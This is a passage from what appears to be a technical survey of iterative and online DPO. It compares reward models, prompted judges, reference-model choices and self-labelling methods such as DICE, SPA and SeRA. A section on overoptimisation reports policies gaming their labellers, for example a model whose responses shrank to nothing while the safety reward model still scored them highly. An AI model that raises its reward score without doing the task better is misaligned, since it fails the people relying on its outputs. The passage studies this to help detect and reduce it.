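| Skywork | 60.9 | 61.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

Compared with labelling random pairs, active selection made little difference to the win rate with the three reward models and lowered it by 19 points with GPT-5-mini. On UltraFeedback prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and GPT-5 as the labeller, the win rate was 54.7 percent with random pairs and 49.0 percent with active selection. A cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because a policy's own responses are already informative enough.

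Active selection sometimes prevented severe damage, but not reliably. Gemma-2B lost an average of 12 points of benchmark accuracy when it trained on random harmlessness pairs that DeBERTa had labelled, and almost none with active selection. On UltraFeedback prompts, again with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B gained about 1 point with random pairs and lost 9 with active selection.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and did not test best-against-worst pairing. Best-against-worst pairing requires a score for every response, which is practical when a small reward model does the scoring. Active methods aim to save labels, which matters more when each label comes from a person or an expensive model.

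### Which model should the policy stay close to?

Dong and colleagues kept the original model as the reference throughout, as did Guo and colleagues. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the reference should instead be the model that wrote the current training responses. They draw on trust regions in reinforcement learning, which limit each update to policies similar to the one that collected the data. Labels on one model's responses are a poor guide for a policy that writes very different text, so the policy should change only a little before new labels arrive.

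They tested this with Gemma-2B, using 10,000 prompts for each task in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The DeBERTa reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that scored higher than the dataset's reference text. Every DPO run used the same total number of training pairs.

| Training | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
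| Starting model | 38.8 | 66.2 | 51.2 |
| Offline DPO | 72.0 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Online DPO, original reference | 77.2 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Online DPO, sampler as reference (BPO) | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.7 |

Changing the reference added 12 points on summaries and much less on the other tasks. Xu and colleagues tested whether BPO did better simply because its reference model improved during training. They used a finished BPO model as the fixed reference for ordinary online DPO. That setup still did worse than BPO, so the quality of the reference was not the main cause.

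Another possible cause is that BPO lets the policy move further. If the reference changes before every update, both implicit rewards are zero whenever training computes the gradient. Every pair then gets the same weight, and nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the original model. When training proceeds in rounds, replacing the reference applies the reward again each time, as Kim and colleagues warned. If every round reaches the exact optimum for a fixed reward $r$, the policy after $T$ rounds is

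$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

Three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same target as one round with $\beta = 0.033$. Xu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for every method, so some of BPO's advantage may come from a weaker penalty on leaving the starting model. Running ordinary online DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would help separate the two explanations.

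BPO was also unstable when Xu and colleagues trained a single LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Performance deteriorated early in training. Training five adapters and merging them fixed the problem, but using a slow-moving average of the policy as the reference did not.

A policy can also stay close to both models. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, penalise distance from the original reference and, separately, from the current sampler $\pi_t$. With $\beta$ as the strength of the first penalty and $\gamma$ as the strength of the second, the best next policy is

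$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}}\;\pi_t(y \mid x)^{\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta+\gamma}\right)$$

Repeated updates settle where $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$, which gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, the same target as in ordinary DPO. The penalty on leaving the sampler makes each step smaller but doesn't change this target. The method therefore addresses the problem raised in BPO, that labels lose their relevance, and keeps the original model as an anchor.

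### Scores, pairwise rankings and prompted choices

Three kinds of external labeller are common. A scalar reward model scores one response at a time. A pairwise ranker reads two responses together and estimates the probability that one is better. A prompted language model follows written instructions to judge responses, without special training for the task.

Dong and colleagues built all three from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, where a labeller must identify the better of two responses. To build the ranker, they fine-tuned the model to answer "A" or "B" after reading both responses, with the order randomised. The ranker's preference for response A is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". The table gives accuracy in percent.

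| Labeller | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise ranker | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

Training on preference data helped in every category. On the hard chat comparisons, the prompted model did worse than guessing. The ranker clearly beat the scalar model only on reasoning, perhaps because seeing two solutions side by side makes it easier to find where one goes wrong. An implicit reward would have to approach these accuracies to replace a trained labeller on such tests.

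Dong and colleagues nevertheless chose the scalar model for training. Scoring 8 responses takes 8 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. With 16 responses, the numbers are 16 and 120. A length penalty is also easy to subtract from a score. Pairwise rankers can still take little compute if they are small enough. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a ranker with 0.4 billion parameters labelled the pairs for a model that reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2.

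When prompted to judge responses, an 8-billion-parameter model does poorly, and larger models do better. He et al. tested ten models, up to GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each model judged pairs of responses both by scoring them separately, with the higher score winning, and by choosing directly between them. Scoring agreed with human preferences more often than direct choice in all 28 comparisons the paper reports. For Llama 3.1 405B, scoring agreed 79 percent of the time on summaries, 74 percent on helpfulness and 82 percent on harmlessness, compared with 73, 68 and 60 percent for direct choice.

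He and colleagues handled position bias by measuring agreement in each order and averaging the two results, which probably makes direct choices look worse than they need to. Suppose an annotator gives the better response a 90 percent chance when it comes first and a 40 percent chance when it comes second. It is right in only the first order, so its agreement is 50 percent. Guo and colleagues average the probabilities before choosing a winner, so the better response gets 65 percent and the label is correct.

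It is also unclear how much the extra agreement helps training. He et al. used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the trained policies' responses with the datasets' reference responses. The methods below all trained policies online with AI labels. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, like PPO. Direct advantage regression fine-tunes the policy on its own responses, giving more weight to those with above-average scores.

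| Method | AI label | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Choice | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| PPO | Score | 65.9 | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| RLOO | Score | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Direct advantage regression | Score | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 |

RLOO with scores performed about as well as DPO with choices. Performance varied far more among the methods that used scores, especially on summaries, so the training algorithm seems to have mattered more than the form of the label. None of these runs turned scores into pairs and trained on them with DPO, which would have been the most direct test.

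### The cost of labels and the problem of stale scores

Setting up a scalar reward model takes a lot of work, because someone has to collect preference data and train the model, although public datasets now remove much of the need for collection. Once trained, the model takes little computation to use. Dong and colleagues report 8 responses per prompt in one place and 16 in another, so each round needed either 160,000 or 320,000 scores. An 8-billion-parameter model can produce these in bulk. A large prompted judge needs no preference data, but each label takes much more computation, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of requests.

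People cannot easily label a few pairs after every update, so it helps to collect their labels in a few large batches. Xu and colleagues split the same total number of pairs between two labelling phases and updated the policy in between. BPO's win rate was 80.2 percent on summaries and 89.1 percent on helpfulness, compared with 72.0 and 82.2 percent for offline DPO, which collects every label in one phase. Updating the policy once between phases therefore brought a substantial part of the benefit of labelling fresh responses.

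Another way to save money is to use an expensive model's feedback to guide a cheaper grader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the policy writes plans for AI alignment experiments. Claude Opus 4.5, a large Anthropic model, gives detailed written feedback on a limited number of them. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 receives that feedback and is the regular grader. The paper treats training directly on the larger model's scores as the upper limit on performance, but considers it too costly to be practical.

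Even an accurate reward model can become less accurate as the policy trains, because it learned from responses that other models wrote and the policy's responses keep changing. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which responses became, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model. Collecting fresh responses does not solve this if the reward model stays the same. Guo and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to use a general language model as the annotator, since its judgement does not depend on one preference dataset. Such a model can still make mistakes on unusual text.

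The other remedy is to keep training the reward model. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, did this for mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. They labelled solutions with a process reward model, which scores each step. Each solution received the score of its weakest step, since one bad step can make the answer wrong. In every round, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, marked the steps in the policy's latest solutions. The process reward model trained on those marks and then selected the pairs for the next round of DPO.

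Over three rounds, the policy's average score on the mathematics tests rose from 62.7 to 65.8. The reward model also became better at finding errors in ProcessBench, a test built for that purpose, and at choosing the best of 64 solutions. The policy's gain combines the effects of new responses and a better labeller, so we can't tell how much the reward model's updates contributed. Those updates required only about 7,500 requests to DeepSeek-V3 per round.

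### When the score rises and quality falls

When a policy is trained on an imperfect measure, it can learn to get high scores without writing better answers. This is called overoptimisation. At first, improving the answers may be the easiest way to raise the score. Later, the policy may gain more from features that the labeller overvalues.

Oh and colleagues found extreme cases. Policies trained on DeBERTa's labels often won more than 90 percent of comparisons on harmlessness prompts, as judged by DeBERTa itself, but lost general ability. When asked what naphthalene does, one trained model replied with a statement about an election. In another run, Gemma-2B trained on labels from Beaver-7B, the safety reward model. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 updates and 4 after 300. By update 500, every response in the sample was empty, yet the win rate had passed 70 percent.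 An empty response contains no harmful content, and Beaver-7B evidently scored it above most of the starting model's answers.

In their BPO experiments, Xu and colleagues used the same DeBERTa model to label the training responses and to judge the trained policy. The high win rates show that the policy learned what DeBERTa rewards, but its other abilities may have declined.

A better reward model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. When Skywork labelled random UltraFeedback pairs, the three policies lost about 10 points of benchmark accuracy on average, with standard deviations of 16 to 18 points. These figures are consistent with two normal runs and one that lost about 30 points. Policies trained on labels from prompted GPT-5 models did not collapse in this way on the same dataset. However, Oh and colleagues used a different, larger policy and one-fifth of the learning rate in those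 runs, so the choice of judge may not fully explain the difference.

Milder overoptimisation is harder to notice. Dong and colleagues could raise their model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 44.8 percent, but its results on academic tests fell significantly. After people compared responses to some randomly chosen prompts, they kept the version with a 31.3 percent win rate. Longer responses are another common symptom. In He and colleagues' helpfulness experiments, responses averaged 275 characters after offline DPO and 654 after online DPO with AI choices.

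Some remedies change the score. Dong and colleagues measured how closely scores tracked length among responses to the same prompt. The average correlation was 0.19 for an older reward model, UltraRM-13B, and 0.06 for theirs, which had trained on additional data where the preferred response was often the shorter one. They also tested an explicit penalty,

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

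where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This handles length but leaves any other bias in place. A reward model may, for example, give higher scores to text in the style of the language model from which it was built.

Other remedies limit how far the policy can exploit the score, by keeping the original reference model, raising $\beta$ or stopping early, but they also limit real improvement. Evaluating with a different judge and with ordinary benchmarks can reveal the damage, though only after it has begun. Tu and colleagues addressed the problem more directly in mathematics, by taking wrong answers that their process reward model had scored highly and using them as the losing responses in training pairs. One round of DPO with these pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 56.7 to 64.0, compared with 62.8 for pairs chosen using only the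 process reward model.

### Replacing the reward model with checkable answers

Tu and colleagues could find those highly scored mistakes because the problems had known answers. Those answers can also supply the labels by themselves, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. Labelling with the answers alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to 63.0 after one round, about the same as using the process reward model.

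They then dropped the reward model and ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 8,000 problems. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2 percent. Four models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning averaged roughly 44 to 49 percent. Training one of these took a day and a half on 32 H100 GPUs, while the DPO run took about a day on four A800s, which are slower. DPO was behind all four on MATH500, at 74.8 percent, but well ahead on AMC23, at 67.5 percent. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so three fewer correct answers there would have lowered DPO's overall average by 1.5 points.

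Checking answers stays reliable as the policy changes, and the policy can't raise its score by writing longer or more pleasingly. It can still reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The method also needs at least one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. With 8 attempts, a policy that solves a problem half the time has a 99 percent chance of producing a usable pair. The chance falls to 8 percent at a success rate of 1 percent, and to 34 percent at a success rate of 95 percent. Hard problems therefore contribute little at first, and easy ones stop contributing as the policy improves. After progress had nearly stopped, Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2 in the later rounds, and the greater variety improved results a little further.

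The starting model mattered more than the labeller in the single-round tests. The best labelling method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 7.3 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 1.1, from 25.4 to 26.5. An external labeller can pick the better of the policy's responses, but training still depends on the policy producing responses worth learning from.

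## How can a model's own likelihoods rank its responses?

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, and those probabilities can rank its responses without a reward model, a judge or a list of correct answers. Researchers turn the probabilities into scores in three main ways, which can rank the same two responses differently.

### Three scores from the same probabilities

The simplest score is the response's log-probability under the policy. Dividing it by the number of tokens, $|y|$, gives the average log-probability per token. The implicit reward compares the policy with a reference model:

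$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here are the scores for responses A and B from the worked example of the DPO loss, assuming A has 20 tokens and B has 16.

| Score | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −40 | −38 | B |
| Log-probability per token | −2.00 | −2.38 | A |
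| Implicit reward ($\beta = 0.1$) | 0.2 | −0.3 | A |

The per-token score agrees with the implicit reward here only because of the responses' lengths. Suppose B had ended with ten extra tokens of predictable filler, each with a log-probability of −0.5. Its total would fall to −43 and its average would rise to −1.65. Both rankings would reverse, with A now ahead on raw log-probability and B ahead on the per-token score, even though B's substance had not changed. If the reference model assigned the filler the same log-probabilities, B's implicit reward would stay at −0.3.

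Raw log-probability favours short responses, because each extra token adds a log-probability of at most zero. It also favours stock phrases, because it scores one exact wording. If a good answer has a thousand equally good phrasings, each gets only a small share of the probability. Using this score as a measure of quality assumes that the model's most typical text is also its best. However, any language model can compute it without preference training or a second model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses it as the reward in a self-training loop, training on the difference between two responses' log-probabilities without converting that difference to a win or a loss.

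Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens removes the direct penalty on length, but predictable padding can raise the average. SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, uses this average as its reward and trains the policy to make it higher for preferred responses. After that training, the average reflects information from the preference labels, whereas in an ordinary model it mostly measures how predictable the text is.

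With the implicit reward, whatever both models find equally likely cancels out. What remains is the change that training made, so the score is useful only if that change had something to do with quality. Normally this means the policy has already had DPO on somebody's labels. (The value of $\beta$ makes no difference to the ranking, since it multiplies every score equally.)

Implicit rewards save a lot of time because both models only have to process each response, without generating any text. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with a prompted self-judge, where the policy writes an assessment of each response. With a 7-billion-parameter model, labelling took 4.3 hours with implicit rewards and 54.6 hours with written assessments.

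### Reusing a finished DPO model as its own labeller

Rafailov and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a DPO policy might label its own responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tried it with a method they call DICE. They started from two public models that had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback: Zephyr-7B-beta, built on Mistral-7B, and Llama-3-8B-DPO. They also kept about 10,000 of the UltraFeedback pairs. Each round has these steps:

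1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. Each response gets its implicit reward minus a penalty for length.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a training pair.
4. Some of the old UltraFeedback pairs join the new ones.
5. DPO trains the policy on 9,600 pairs, with the policy from the start of the round as the reference.

In the first round, the implicit reward measures how DPO changed the model, and in the second, how the first round changed it.

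The penalty has the same form as the one Dong and colleagues tested, $\hat r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, with length in characters. Chen and colleagues search for the penalty strength $\alpha$ that makes winners and losers equally long on average. The search takes little compute because it only re-ranks responses that already have scores. Winners averaged 1,031 characters longer than losers without a penalty, and 21 characters shorter with $\alpha = 0.023$.

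Chen and colleagues attribute this length bias to annotators who prefer long answers. There is also a mathematical reason to expect it, whatever the annotators prefer. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens. When the policy samples the next token, that token's average contribution is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;\geq\; 0$$

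where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it and the KL divergence is between the two models' predictions at that point. On the policy's own responses, extra tokens therefore tend to add reward. Raw log-probability has the opposite bias.

The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and scores for Arena-Hard, with the open model Mistral Large as the Arena-Hard judge.

| Training | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
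|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69 | 10.17 | 18.20 | 22.32 |
| Offline DPO, two more rounds | 4.96 | 1.89 | 21.04 | 24.04 |
| Prompted self-judge, two rounds | 14.14 | 13.47 | 21.80 | 27.99 |
| DICE, one round | 19.03 | 18.15 | 25.08 | 33.52 |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.71 | 18.45 | 27.55 | 39.13 |

The offline runs kept training on the old pairs, and Zephyr's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by less than a point in the first extra round and then collapsed, perhaps from overfitting. The prompted self-judge gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 5, which Chen and colleagues think was too coarse to separate good responses from slightly better ones. DICE did better than both methods on each test. A third round lowered the AlpacaEval 2 results of both models.

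Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B scores 22.92 on AlpacaEval 2, about 5 points below the final DICE model. Dong and colleagues' Llama-3-8B policy reached 31.3 with a trained reward model, but it started from a different model and used different data.

Chen and colleagues describe DICE as needing no external feedback, but this is true only of the extra rounds, since the implicit reward gets its information from the earlier DPO training. They also call the UltraFeedback pairs human preference data, although GPT-4 supplied the labels. DICE may therefore benefit on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge is closely related to GPT-4. The Arena-Hard results ease this concern, because a model from another company ranked the methods in much the same way.

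### How much the length penalty and the old pairs matter

Most of DICE's first-round gain depended on the length penalty. The following Zephyr runs used only self-labelled pairs.

| Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32 | 2,570 |
| $\alpha = 0.023$ | 18.88 | 2,109 |
| $\alpha = 0.046$ | 14.40 | 876 |

Without the length penalty, training raised the model's win rate by less than a point. The win rate in the table already corrects for length, so the 5.6 points that the penalty added probably reflect better content as well as shorter answers. The unpenalised pairs probably differed mainly in length, so the model could learn little else from them. Doubling the penalty favoured short responses too strongly. Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the pairs unchanged and adding a length term to the DPO loss, which gave a win rate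 of 16.30 at best.

Mixing in old pairs, which Chen and colleagues call experience replay, had a smaller effect. Zephyr did best when half of the training pairs were old, with a win rate of 20.71, compared with 18.88 for new pairs alone and 13.40 for old pairs alone. But it scored only 17.87 when a quarter of the pairs were old, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Llama did best when a tenth of the pairs were old, at 27.55, and scored 26.93 with none. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes better responses and needs less old data.

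They chose these proportions and $\beta$ using AlpacaEval 2 results, so the headline figures are somewhat optimistic. As a check, they also compared the proportions on Arena-Hard, and the same ones did best, though for Llama there was no difference between a tenth and none.

The self-labelled pairs also worked with other losses. Zephyr reached 18.51 after one round with IPO, compared with 14.83 when trained with IPO on the old pairs. With a third loss, KTO, the improvement was only about 1 point. Using PPO to maximise the implicit reward directly gave 13.32, barely above the starting model.

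### Starting from 2,000 labels

DICE starts from a model already trained with DPO on all of UltraFeedback. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how well their method, SPA, works with far fewer labels. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. They ran DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 3.3 percent of the total, and set the other labels aside.

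Three rounds of self-labelling followed, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher implicit reward was labelled as preferred. SPA always measures this reward against the initial model, which has had no preference training, while the DPO loss uses the policy from the previous round as its reference. Scoring the responses to 10,000 prompts took one to two hours on four GPUs, about as long as generating them.

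With only two responses per prompt, many pairs are close calls. The labels hide this, because a pair with an implied preference of 51 percent gets the same label as one with 99 percent. SPA therefore softens the least certain tenth of the labels. For those pairs the loss becomes

$$-\,0.9\,\log p_\theta(y_w \succ y_l) \;-\; 0.1\,\log p_\theta(y_l \succ y_w)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the policy's implied preference. The ordinary loss keeps falling as $p_\theta(y_w \succ y_l)$ approaches 1, but this one is lowest at 0.9, so training stops pushing the two responses apart once the policy is 90 percent confident. This is called label smoothing.

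To find the uncertain pairs, SPA could use the policy in training, but that policy is a close descendant of the model that gave the labels and is likely to repeat its mistakes. Kim, Lee and colleagues instead approximate a model with more preference training. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit, and they extrapolate from the reference's logits $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ through the policy's logits $h_\theta$:

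$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

If the reference gives a token a logit of 1 and the policy gives it 2, then with $\lambda = 1/2$ the extrapolated logit is 2.5. The calculation adds almost no compute because DPO computes both sets of logits anyway. It's less clear how independent the extrapolated ranking is of the policy's own. Extrapolation stretches every gap between implicit rewards by the same factor, which on its own would leave the pairs in the same order. The order changes only because the new probabilities have to be rescaled to sum to one at each token, and this correction differs between responses.

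### What SPA's results depend on

Every model in the table started from a Mistral-7B base. PairRM is a small pairwise ranker. The prompted judge is a copy of the initial model that Kim, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on the 2,000 pairs to compare responses.

| Training | Labels behind it | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | None | 7.58 | 4.72 |
| DPO on the seed pairs | 2,000 | 9.03 | 7.68 |
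| Zephyr recipe, offline DPO | About 60,000 | 11.75 | 10.03 |
| Iterative DPO, prompted judge | 2,000 | 9.28 | 9.18 |
| Iterative DPO, PairRM | About 500,000 | 11.87 | 9.46 |
| SPA | 2,000 | 15.39 | 21.13 |

SPA did better than offline DPO trained on 30 times as many labels. Some of that advantage must come from training on fresh responses, which offline DPO didn't do. Comparing SPA with PairRM and the prompted judge is fairer, because they labelled fresh responses too.

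Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute SPA's lead over PairRM to the policy's responses drifting away from PairRM's training data. PairRM stays fixed as this happens, while SPA's labeller changes along with the policy. The results fit this explanation, since the two methods were close after the first round and separated in the second. However, PairRM can produce much better results than it did here, since it was the ranker behind the 26.4 percent win rate that Dong and colleagues cite. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10, PairRM was slightly ahead of SPA, at 6.98 to 6.94.

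The evidence conflicts on whether implicit rewards give more accurate labels than explicit reward models. Chen and colleagues found implicit rewards more accurate than a reward model trained on the same data, but *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that explicit models classify generated responses better.

Most of SPA's gain came from the basic self-labelling, which reached a win rate of 14.41 without label smoothing or extrapolation. Smoothing raised it to 14.70, and adding extrapolation raised it to 15.39. These increases are smaller than the chance variation from the choice of seed pairs. With three different sets of 2,000 pairs, the win rate after two rounds was 16.23, 13.77 and 16.38.

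The number of seed labels mattered more. After two rounds, SPA scored 10.36 with 0.8 percent of UltraFeedback's labels, 12.36 with 1.7 percent, 16.23 with 3.3 percent and 18.52 with 10 percent. DPO on the seed pairs alone scored between 7.68 and 11.37. Self-labelling added more when the seed set was larger, which would be expected if the added rounds extended what the model had learned in the first.

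SPA has no length penalty by default, and its answers grew from an average of 901 characters in the initial model to 1,802 after DPO on the seed pairs and 2,749 after two rounds of self-labelling. Adding a penalty cut the last figure to 2,448 but lowered the win rate from 16.23 to 14.46, whereas in DICE the penalty improved the win rate. DICE took the best and worst of 16 responses and SPA took two at random, so length could decide SPA's labels less often. SPA also capped responses at 300 tokens when collecting pairs.

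The initial model was weak, and stronger models gained less. The table shows length-controlled win rates for three others, each with the same share of labels.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO on seed pairs | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.88 | 7.02 | 9.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.40 | 24.17 | 25.03 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 26.51 | 27.70 | 28.77 |

For the two stronger models, Llama-3 and Phi-3, self-labelling added about 1 point to DPO on the seed pairs. Llama-3's raw win rate rose by more than 9 points, which suggests that much of the change was in length. The DICE, SPA and SeRA experiments all used models of at most 14 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Current models have had far more preference training and reinforcement learning before release. The small gains for Llama-3 and Phi-3 give some reason to expect less from the method on current models, although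 DICE improved its Llama model by 9 points.

### Which reference should the score use?

DICE and SPA use the same formula but measure change from different starting points. Write $s_0$ for the change in a response's log-probability during the initial DPO training, and $s_1$ for the change during the first round of self-labelling. In the second round, the methods then rank responses by these quantities (leaving out $\beta$ and the length penalty):

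| Method | Score in the second round |
|---|---|
| DICE | $s_1$ |
| SPA | $s_0 + s_1$ |
| SeRA | $0.3\,s_0 + 0.7\,s_1$ |

Outside labels shaped all of $s_0$, but they influenced $s_1$ only through the first round's self-labels, unless the mixture included some of the original pairs. DICE and SeRA keep original pairs in every round, so the latest change still contains some outside information. SPA trains only on self-labelled pairs, and its score still reflects the seed labels because its reference is fixed.

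Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this choice by taking the policy after one round of SPA and running a second round with four different labellers, without label smoothing.

| Labeller | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy after round one) | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Implicit reward, initial model as reference | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Implicit reward, previous policy as reference | 13.73 | 17.66 |
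| PairRM | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| Raw log-probability, no reference | 12.83 | 12.35 |

This is a rare direct comparison of two likelihood signals. The implicit reward beat raw log-probability with either reference model, and the initial model was the better reference. But these seem to be single runs, and the gap of about 2 points between the best implicit reward and raw log-probability is no larger than the gap between SPA's best- and worst-performing seed sets. Raw log-probability also improved the policy's length-corrected win rate by 2 points but barely changed its uncorrected win rate, which is consistent with a signal that favours short answers.

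The initial reference model can also replace preference labels entirely. In another experiment, Kim, Lee and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the policy and the Mistral-7B base model as the reference. The implicit reward then measures how much more likely instruction tuning made a response. Self-labelling with this score raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.14 to 11.59 and the MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 7.12. The gains are small, but they suggest that the change between two models can be informative even if neither was trained on the seed pairs.

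### Discarding pairs as well as labelling them

Each method so far uses the implicit reward on new responses. SeRA also uses it on the original dataset, which is already labelled. SeRA is based on the implicit reward margin, which is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's.

The first round was ordinary offline DPO. Before each later round, Ko and colleagues computed the margin of every original pair and kept the 70 percent with the largest margins. They also had the policy write four responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst by implicit reward. The self-labelled pairs with the largest margins replaced the discarded 30 percent, so the training set stayed the same size.

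A pair has a negative margin when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one. SeRA drops these pairs first, whereas the ordinary DPO loss gives them the largest updates. Dropping them makes sense if the labels are often wrong. Ko and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn the main pattern in their data first and memorise its errors later, so a policy that has trained for one round may be able to identify bad labels. However, SeRA also removes correctly labelled pairs that the policy has yet to learn.

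The table shows each trained model's win rate, in percent, against its fine-tuned starting model on UltraFeedback's test prompts, as judged by Claude 3. For the last row, Ko and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding twice as many self-labelled pairs as the original dataset contains.

| Training | TinyLlama-1.1B | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.8 | 57.5 | 65.6 |
| DPO repeated in rounds | 64.4 | 65.9 | 81.8 |
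| SeRA | 73.1 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| SeRA, more self-labelled pairs | 79.5 | 76.6 | 90.6 |

Unlike the AlpacaEval 2 figures for DICE and SPA, these figures are not statistically corrected for length, although the judge was told to ignore length. The pattern was less regular on other prompts. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Mistral scored slightly lower with standard SeRA (86.9) than with DPO in rounds (89.0), and TinyLlama did worse with more self-labelled pairs than with fewer.

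Selection seems to have contributed more than self-labelling. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about dialogue, TinyLlama scored 56.7 with DPO, 63.0 with repeated DPO, 65.4 with selection alone, and 66.1 with both selection and self-labelled pairs. On summaries, it scored 61.0 with selection alone and 62.7 with both. When a Mistral-based reward model labelled fresh responses instead, TinyLlama scored 64.6 on dialogue and 59.5 on summaries, both lower than with selection alone.

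Ko and colleagues tested whether selection removes bad labels by swapping the winner and loser in a random 40 percent of UltraFeedback pairs. TinyLlama's win rate fell from 64.4 to 56.2 with repeated DPO. With SeRA it fell from 73.1 to 68.3, still higher than every other method compared, including two variants of DPO designed for noisy labels.

They also argue that selection stops the policy from learning to prefer length for its own sake. Response length explained 13 percent of the variation in TinyLlama's implicit rewards for the preferred responses after training on all the pairs, and 8 percent after training on pairs selected by margin. When they instead selected pairs by the reference model's log-probability, length explained 57 percent, with longer responses scoring lower. GPT-4's quality scores explained only about 8 percent of the variation, with or without selection by margin, but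 this figure pools responses to different prompts, and implicit rewards are only comparable within a prompt.

SeRA also works with the per-token score. Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama with SimPO's loss and used SimPO's reward for both selection and labelling. The win rate on UltraFeedback's test prompts was 71.6, compared with 64.6 for ordinary SimPO. SimPO had first fitted this score to the preference labels, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an untrained per-token score would work.

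*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also selects training pairs by the gap in implicit reward, which it treats as a measure of difficulty. Oh and colleagues used the same gap to decide which fresh pairs an outside model should label, and found it little better than choosing at random. The two results are compatible, because a large gap may be a good sign that a pair's existing label is right even if it doesn't show which pairs are worth sending to an outside model.

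### Implicit rewards for images

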